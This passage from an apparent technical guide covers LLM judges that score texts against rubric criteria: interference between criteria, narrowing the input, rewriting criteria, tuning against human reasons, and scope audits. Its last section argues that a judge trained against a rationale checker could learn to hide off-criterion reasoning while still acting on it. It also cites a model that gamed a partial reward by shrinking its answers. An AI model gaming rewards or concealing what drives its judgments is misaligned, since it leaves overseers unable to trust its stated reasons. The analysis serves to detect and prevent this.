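The paper stresses that all of a conversation's verdicts matched in only 36% of HealthBench cases. Conversations have up to ten criteria, so a change in one out of nine verdicts overall is enough to produce that figure. Chance explains few of the changes, since repeating a request with a different random seed changed at most 2% of verdicts. On ResearchQA, the average gap between separate and joint scores grew from 0.20 points with two criteria in the request to 0.36 with eight.

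Interference between criteria is a separate problem from criterion leakage, which Hu, Gao and colleagues found even when they asked about one criterion at a time. Shuffling the order of the criteria changed nearly as many verdicts as switching from separate calls to a joint one, so much of the interference may have little to do with the content of the other criteria.

The proposed remedy, called SARA, trains the judge to write each analysis in a joint request as it would have written it in a separate one. The judge assesses all the criteria together, and the software cuts its output into one analysis per criterion. A slowly updated copy of the judge then reads each analysis with only that criterion in the prompt. Training reduces the loss

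*L* = (1/|*A*|) · Σᵢ Σₜ *D*(*p*ₜ, *q*ₜ⁽ⁱ⁾) + 0.4 · *L*_format

where *p*ₜ is the judge's probability distribution for token *t* when it sees every criterion, *q*ₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the copy's distribution when it sees only criterion *i*, *A* is the set of tokens in the analyses, and *D* measures the distance between two distributions. The sum over *t* covers the tokens of analysis *i*. *L*_format keeps the layout and the verdict lines intact.

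SARA raised the share of Qwen3-8B's ResearchQA verdicts that stayed the same between joint and separate calls from 77% to 91%, but it did not help Qwen3-32B on HealthBench. Greater consistency with separate calls also does not guarantee greater accuracy. Measured against GPT-4.1's verdicts on HealthBench, the untrained Qwen3-8B did better in joint calls (77.3%) than in separate ones (72.9%), and SARA lowered these figures to 73.1% and 70.6%. For the two larger Qwen models, scores in joint and separate calls were within two points of each other. The researchers note that related criteria may sometimes supply useful context.

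One of their examples shows how interference can change a rationale. Qwen3-14B assessed an answer that named a concept in business ethics without citing a source. Asked about factuality alone, it wrote that the concept was accurate but lacked a citation, and gave a 3. In a joint request, it wrote that the answer "does not provide any factual evidence" and gave a 2. Both rationales are about factuality, so a scope check would pass both.

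Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared separate calls, which ask about one criterion at a time, with joint calls on newer models. They mainly studied decision models, which are classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasons. For comparison, three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) judged 5,003 text-criterion pairs with both kinds of call. The kind of call did not change the study's main conclusions. The LLM judges' accuracy differed significantly from that of the decision model Jev in 8 of 27 comparisons with separate calls and 7 of 27 with joint calls. They repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors in separate calls and 96.8% in joint calls, so asking about one criterion at a time did not remove the errors that the models share.

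In PRIMEAPE, judges that wrote rationales agreed with people less well when each criterion had a separate call, contrary to the usual advice. This is compatible with Sunkavalli's follow-up, in which separate calls roughly halved residual halo. Separate calls keep the verdict on one criterion from influencing the verdict on another, while a joint request lets the judge record a wrong date under consistency instead of fluency. The best grouping probably depends on the judge and the criteria, and a team can compare both on a few hundred texts with human labels.

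Whichever it chooses, the team should use the same criteria in the same order every month. Otherwise, fluency scores may drop for reasons unrelated to the summaries.

### Showing the judge only what the criterion needs

A judge that sees only part of a document can't criticise the rest. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to long documents. In its benchmark, a model drafts a document from an outline, and most requirements apply to a single section, such as explaining the origins of a championship. To test the judge, people labelled 305 cases, 227 as meeting the requirement and 78 as not meeting it. Two models then judged the same cases, either from the full request and the whole document or from a short request and only the passage the requirement covers.

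| Judge | Material | Macro-F1 | Failures caught, of 78 | Good passages rejected, of 227 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Whole document | 0.444 | 4 | 22 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Passage only | 0.558 | 49 | 96 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Whole document | 0.541 | 10 | 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Passage only | 0.730 | 33 | 6 |

Narrowing the material raised macro-F1 by 11 points for Qwen and 19 for Gemma. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that a judge with a long document mostly fails to find the relevant passage. Gemma clearly improved, but Qwen mainly became stricter, and its accuracy fell from 69% to 59% because it now rejected 96 good passages.

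The comparison also favours the narrow version in two ways. The full request listed every other requirement, so the judge had more criteria in view as well as more text. The human annotators had also read only the passage, so a judge that took the rest of the document into account could be marked down for it. The test covers only verdicts, but there is reason to expect less drift in rationales too, since a fluency judge that never receives the minutes can't know that the next meeting is on 14 May.

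A judge can still stray from its criterion when the minutes are withheld. From the boiler summary alone, it can guess that the board decided something and criticize the summary for not saying what. Withholding the minutes also doesn't help when the criterion requires both texts. A judge of consistency must read the minutes and the summary, so it will still see the clumsy phrase.

Narrowing the text a judge sees does harm when the criterion's definition depends on what the team has removed. For example, a section that opens with "The same was true of the garage" is confusing without the text before it. A judge that reads one section at a time can't detect that the fourth repeats or contradicts the second, and it can't assess coherence across the document. The definition should determine what to include. If it mentions the source, the judge needs the source, and if it mentions the order of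 ideas, the judge needs all of them. A little extra text may do no harm. When Goldstein and colleagues gave the judge the whole section instead of the single table or list in question, macro-F1 moved by at most a point.

### Rewriting a criterion that is too broad

Sometimes a judge strays because nobody has told it where the criterion ends. Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) describe a clear case in *Objectify, Don't Delete*. Their company's software drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, and clinicians often complain that material is in the wrong section. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a one-sentence version of this complaint as its criterion and had it read 40 reference notes and 126 copies in which they had planted a misplaced sentence. The judge found every planted sentence but also flagged 28 of the 40 unaltered notes.

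The judge's written reasons helped to explain the false alarms. The team automatically sorted the 64 flags on unaltered notes by the wording of those reasons. In half of them, the judge had objected to material that the team's own rules allow where it appeared, such as family history in the history section. The judge had not seen those rules, so it interpreted the vague criterion using its own idea of a well-ordered note.

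Two changes helped. The team first wrote out what each section may contain, added three worked examples, and had the judge quote the text before classifying it. They then split the complaint into separate questions, each about one kind of material in one section, and asked each one in its own call. They measured the results with Youden's *J*, the share of planted faults caught minus the share of clean notes flagged.

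| Judge | One sentence, no rules | One question, with rules | Separate questions, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | – | 0.45 | 0.67 |

For Gemini, the rules and examples helped more than splitting the complaint. When the team split it by type of content instead of by pairs of sections, the judges still found the planted sentences but again flagged many clean notes.

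The separate questions are better for learning what is wrong with a note, but the single question with rules is better for deciding whether a note has any misplaced material. A note fails if any of the separate questions flags it, so their false alarms add up, and Gemini's *J* drops to 0.51. The same would happen if a team split fluency into six narrow questions and failed every summary that drew at least one objection.

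These faults were planted, which makes them easy to detect. Against the misplacements that clinicians had marked in the reference notes, the team's deployed judges had a precision of 0.24 and a recall of 0.13. Gupta and colleagues point out that many of those marks concern a kind of misplacement that their questions don't cover. That is a fair defence of the judges, but it also means that the questions were too narrow to cover much of what the clinicians objected to.

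### Tuning and monitoring against human reasons

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Netflix, August 2026) gives the fullest account of a judge in use. Netflix generates short texts that tell viewers why it recommends a title, and three judges each check one required criterion. If a judge rejects a text, the system adds the judge's reason to the generator's prompt for the next attempt. After three failed retries, the system drops the text.

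In such a loop, an off-criterion reason does damage even when the verdict is right. Suppose a fluency judge rightly rejects the boiler summary but writes that the main decision is missing. The generator adds the decision, leaves the clumsy phrase alone, and submits a longer summary that is no more fluent.

To tune the judges, Netflix collected about 900 texts with human verdicts, and a written reason for each failure. A meta-judge looks at the cases that both the judge and the person failed, and decides whether their reasons agree. Another model then rewrites the criterion's instructions, using the cases where the verdicts differ and those where the verdicts match but the reasons don't. The team tracks this measure:

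reasoning agreement = (texts failed by both, for the same reason) / (texts failed by people)

If people fail 100 texts, the judge fails 80 of them, and the reasons agree on 60, the measure is 0.60. Both missed failures and wrong reasons lower this score, so an auditor interested only in reasons would also want the rate of agreement among the 80 texts the judge failed, which is 0.75.

Tuning on both reasons and verdicts improved the detection of bad texts more than tuning on verdicts alone for two of the three criteria, over eight random splits of the data. For the third, the original instructions left almost no room for improvement. The meta-judge matched trained raters on 98.6% of 300 pairs of reasons, although comparing two short reasons is easier than judging a text.

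This comparison checks scope only indirectly. If the human reason stays on the criterion, a judge's reason about a different criterion usually won't match it. But the meta-judge is never given texts that the judge passed, so it can't catch a rationale that approves a text while criticizing it on another criterion. A human reason that strays from the criterion would also teach the judge to stray.

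Netflix then has people rate about 300 new texts a week, with at least three raters for each. For each measure *M*, the judge *J* must satisfy

*M*(*J*) ≥ mean(*M*(*H*)) − 2 · sd(*M*(*H*))

where *M*(*H*) are the individual raters' results against the majority verdict. The bar drops when the texts are hard for people too. It also drops when one rater is careless. With raters at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, the mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation about 0.13, so a judge at 0.59 would pass. A breach triggers retuning, and a person must approve the new instructions before they go live. The old ones stay available in case the new ones do worse.

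No breach occurred during a five-week trial, so this part of the system remains untested in actual use. The weekly reading did find several problems that the measures had missed, such as texts that met every criterion but still read oddly. In response, the writing experts changed the guidelines that raters and judges share, so the change applied to both.

### An audit of scope

None of these teams audits scope as such. The following procedure combines their practices with the checker described earlier.

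1. Sample rationales for each criterion separately, at every level of score.
2. Run the checker on each rationale, point by point.
3. Have people confirm the flags and read some unflagged rationales.
4. Find out whether the definition, the prompt or the model is responsible.
5. Repair one cause at a time.
6. Retest on new texts.

Sampling by score matters because rationales for low scores contain more complaints, and so have more chances to stray from the criterion. The auditor then needs to weight the results by how common each score is. Suppose 80% of fluency scores are 5s and the auditor takes 100 rationales from the 5s and 100 from the rest. If 4% of the rationales for 5s stray and 30% of the others do, the plain average is 17%, but the rate in normal use is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 30%, or about 9%.

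Human confirmation needs more than one round of review. Clinicians reviewing the 40 reference notes for Gupta and colleagues first marked 44 sentences as unsupported by the consultation. After an adjudicator ruled on every disagreement between the clinicians and the judge, the count was 102. The adjudicator could see the judge's output, which may have inflated the second figure, but the clinicians had plainly missed many unsupported sentences. For a scope audit, two people should label the points without seeing the checker's answers, and a third should settle disagreements without knowing who gave which answer.

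Finding the cause takes a few small experiments:

| Cause | What the auditor would see | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | People disagree about whether the flagged points are in scope. | Rewrite the definition, with examples on both sides of the line. |
| Prompt | People agree that the points stray, and the points disappear when the auditor withholds the source or changes the grouping. | Keep the change. |
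| Model | The points survive every version of the prompt, but another model doesn't make them. | Change the model or retrain it. |

The retest needs texts that nobody used while making the repair, because a definition rewritten around 50 awkward cases will look good on those 50. It also needs enough texts to estimate the improvement precisely. If 25% of 200 rationales strayed from the criterion before the repair and 15% of 200 new ones stray afterwards, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about 2 to 18 percentage points. A criterion chosen for repair because it had the worst rate of five will tend to look better on the retest through chance alone, so the team should retest the other four as well. The repair may also have changed the style of the rationales, so the team should measure the checker's error rates again.

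Gupta and colleagues used their adjudicated errors to specify changes to the judges but report no results for the revised versions, so their audit identifies faults without showing that the changes fix them.

### What to do with a flagged score

A flag alone doesn't show whether the score is wrong, and subtracting a fixed amount would be guesswork. The safest course is to have the judge score the text again without the information behind the stray reason. For fluency, this means scoring the text without showing the judge the source.

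The team should also rescore a random sample of unflagged texts in the same way. Low scores are flagged more often, and some are low by chance, so rescoring will raise them on average even if the first rationale did no harm. If flagged texts rise by 0.5 points and unflagged texts with the same original scores rise by 0.3, only the 0.2 difference is a plausible effect of the off-criterion reasons.

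Leaving flagged texts out of the average can mislead. Suppose 800 accurate summaries have a mean fluency of 4.5, and 200 inaccurate ones, which really are less fluent, have a mean of 3.5. The overall mean is 4.3. If the judge's reasons mention facts for 5% of the accurate summaries and 50% of the inaccurate ones, dropping the flagged texts leaves 760 and 100, and the mean rises to 4.38. In a comparison of two systems, this would favour the one that makes more factual errors.

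When a single score decides something, such as whether a text reaches the public, a flag is a good reason to have a person review the score. If only averages matter, it may be enough to report how often rationales stray from the criterion alongside them.

### What the checks cost

Separate calls repeat the text in every request, which raises the cost. For Gupta and colleagues, four narrow questions cost $24.71 per 1,000 notes, 4.2 times the $5.90 for a single broad one. Rao and Callison-Burch's figures imply that separate calls cost only about 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as joint ones. A joint call still has to produce a verdict and an explanation for every criterion, which probably accounts for much of its cost.

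A scope checker needs comparatively little compute because it reads a definition and a short rationale and doesn't need the meeting minutes. Human labeling will usually be the main expense. At two minutes per flag, one person needs almost seven hours to confirm 200 flags, and having two people check every flag doubles the total labor.

A team could also have a very cheap model read every rationale and pass only the doubtful ones to a stronger checker. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated such cascades for ordinary verdicts, with Jev first and an LLM judge second. On seven of nine sets of texts, a cascade matched the best LLM judge at less than half its cost. No cascade was much more accurate than the best single judge, because the LLM judges mostly made the same mistakes as Jev. A cascade of scope checkers might well do the same, saving money without improving accuracy much.

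### Training a judge against the checker

A team with a working checker may want to use it in training, so that the judge learns to stay on its criterion. Hu, Lin and colleagues did a mild version of this when they used GPT-4's scope ratings to help select training data for Themis. A stronger version would reward the judge directly:

reward = *A*(*s*) − *λ* · *F*(*a*)

Here *A*(*s*) is how well the score *s* agrees with human scores, *F*(*a*) is the number of out-of-scope points the checker finds in the rationale *a*, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty.

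A judge that lowers a fluency score because the text omits a decision can reduce *F* in two ways. It can stop counting the omission, or it can keep counting it without mentioning it. The second option removes the whole penalty and leaves the score unchanged. If the human scores also contain some halo, ignoring the omission would lower *A* and so reduce the judge's reward. Using the check to select training data has the same weakness, because an evaluation passes if its written analysis stays on the criterion, even when other criteria influenced its rating.

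No study cited here has trained a judge this way and looked for the effect, so this is an argument about incentives, but two findings make it plausible. Marioriyad and colleagues found that judges act on labels they never mention. Models also readily exploit a reward that covers only part of a task. Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of instructions with a reward that checked wording and format but not content. The reward reached its maximum while the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5.

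A scope check can't distinguish between the two outcomes, but a perturbation test can. Suppose that before training, 30% of fluency rationales contained points unrelated to fluency, and changing a date in the summary lowered the fluency score by 0.5 on average.

| | Rationales with stray points | Fall in fluency after a wrong date |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 0.5 |
| After, if the judge learned to ignore the date | 5% | 0.0 |
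| After, if the judge learned not to mention it | 5% | 0.5 |

In the last case, training has made the judge worse for the team's purposes, because the leak is as large as before but the team can no longer detect it by reading the rationales.

It is safer to penalise the judge's scores than its written reasons. The team can train the judge on pairs of summaries that differ only in a fact, and penalise any difference between their fluency scores. The training data also needs pairs that differ in fluency, so that the judge doesn't learn to give every summary the same score. Because the scope checker isn't used in training, the judge isn't rewarded for leaving things out of its reasons, and the team can still use the checker to examine what it writes.
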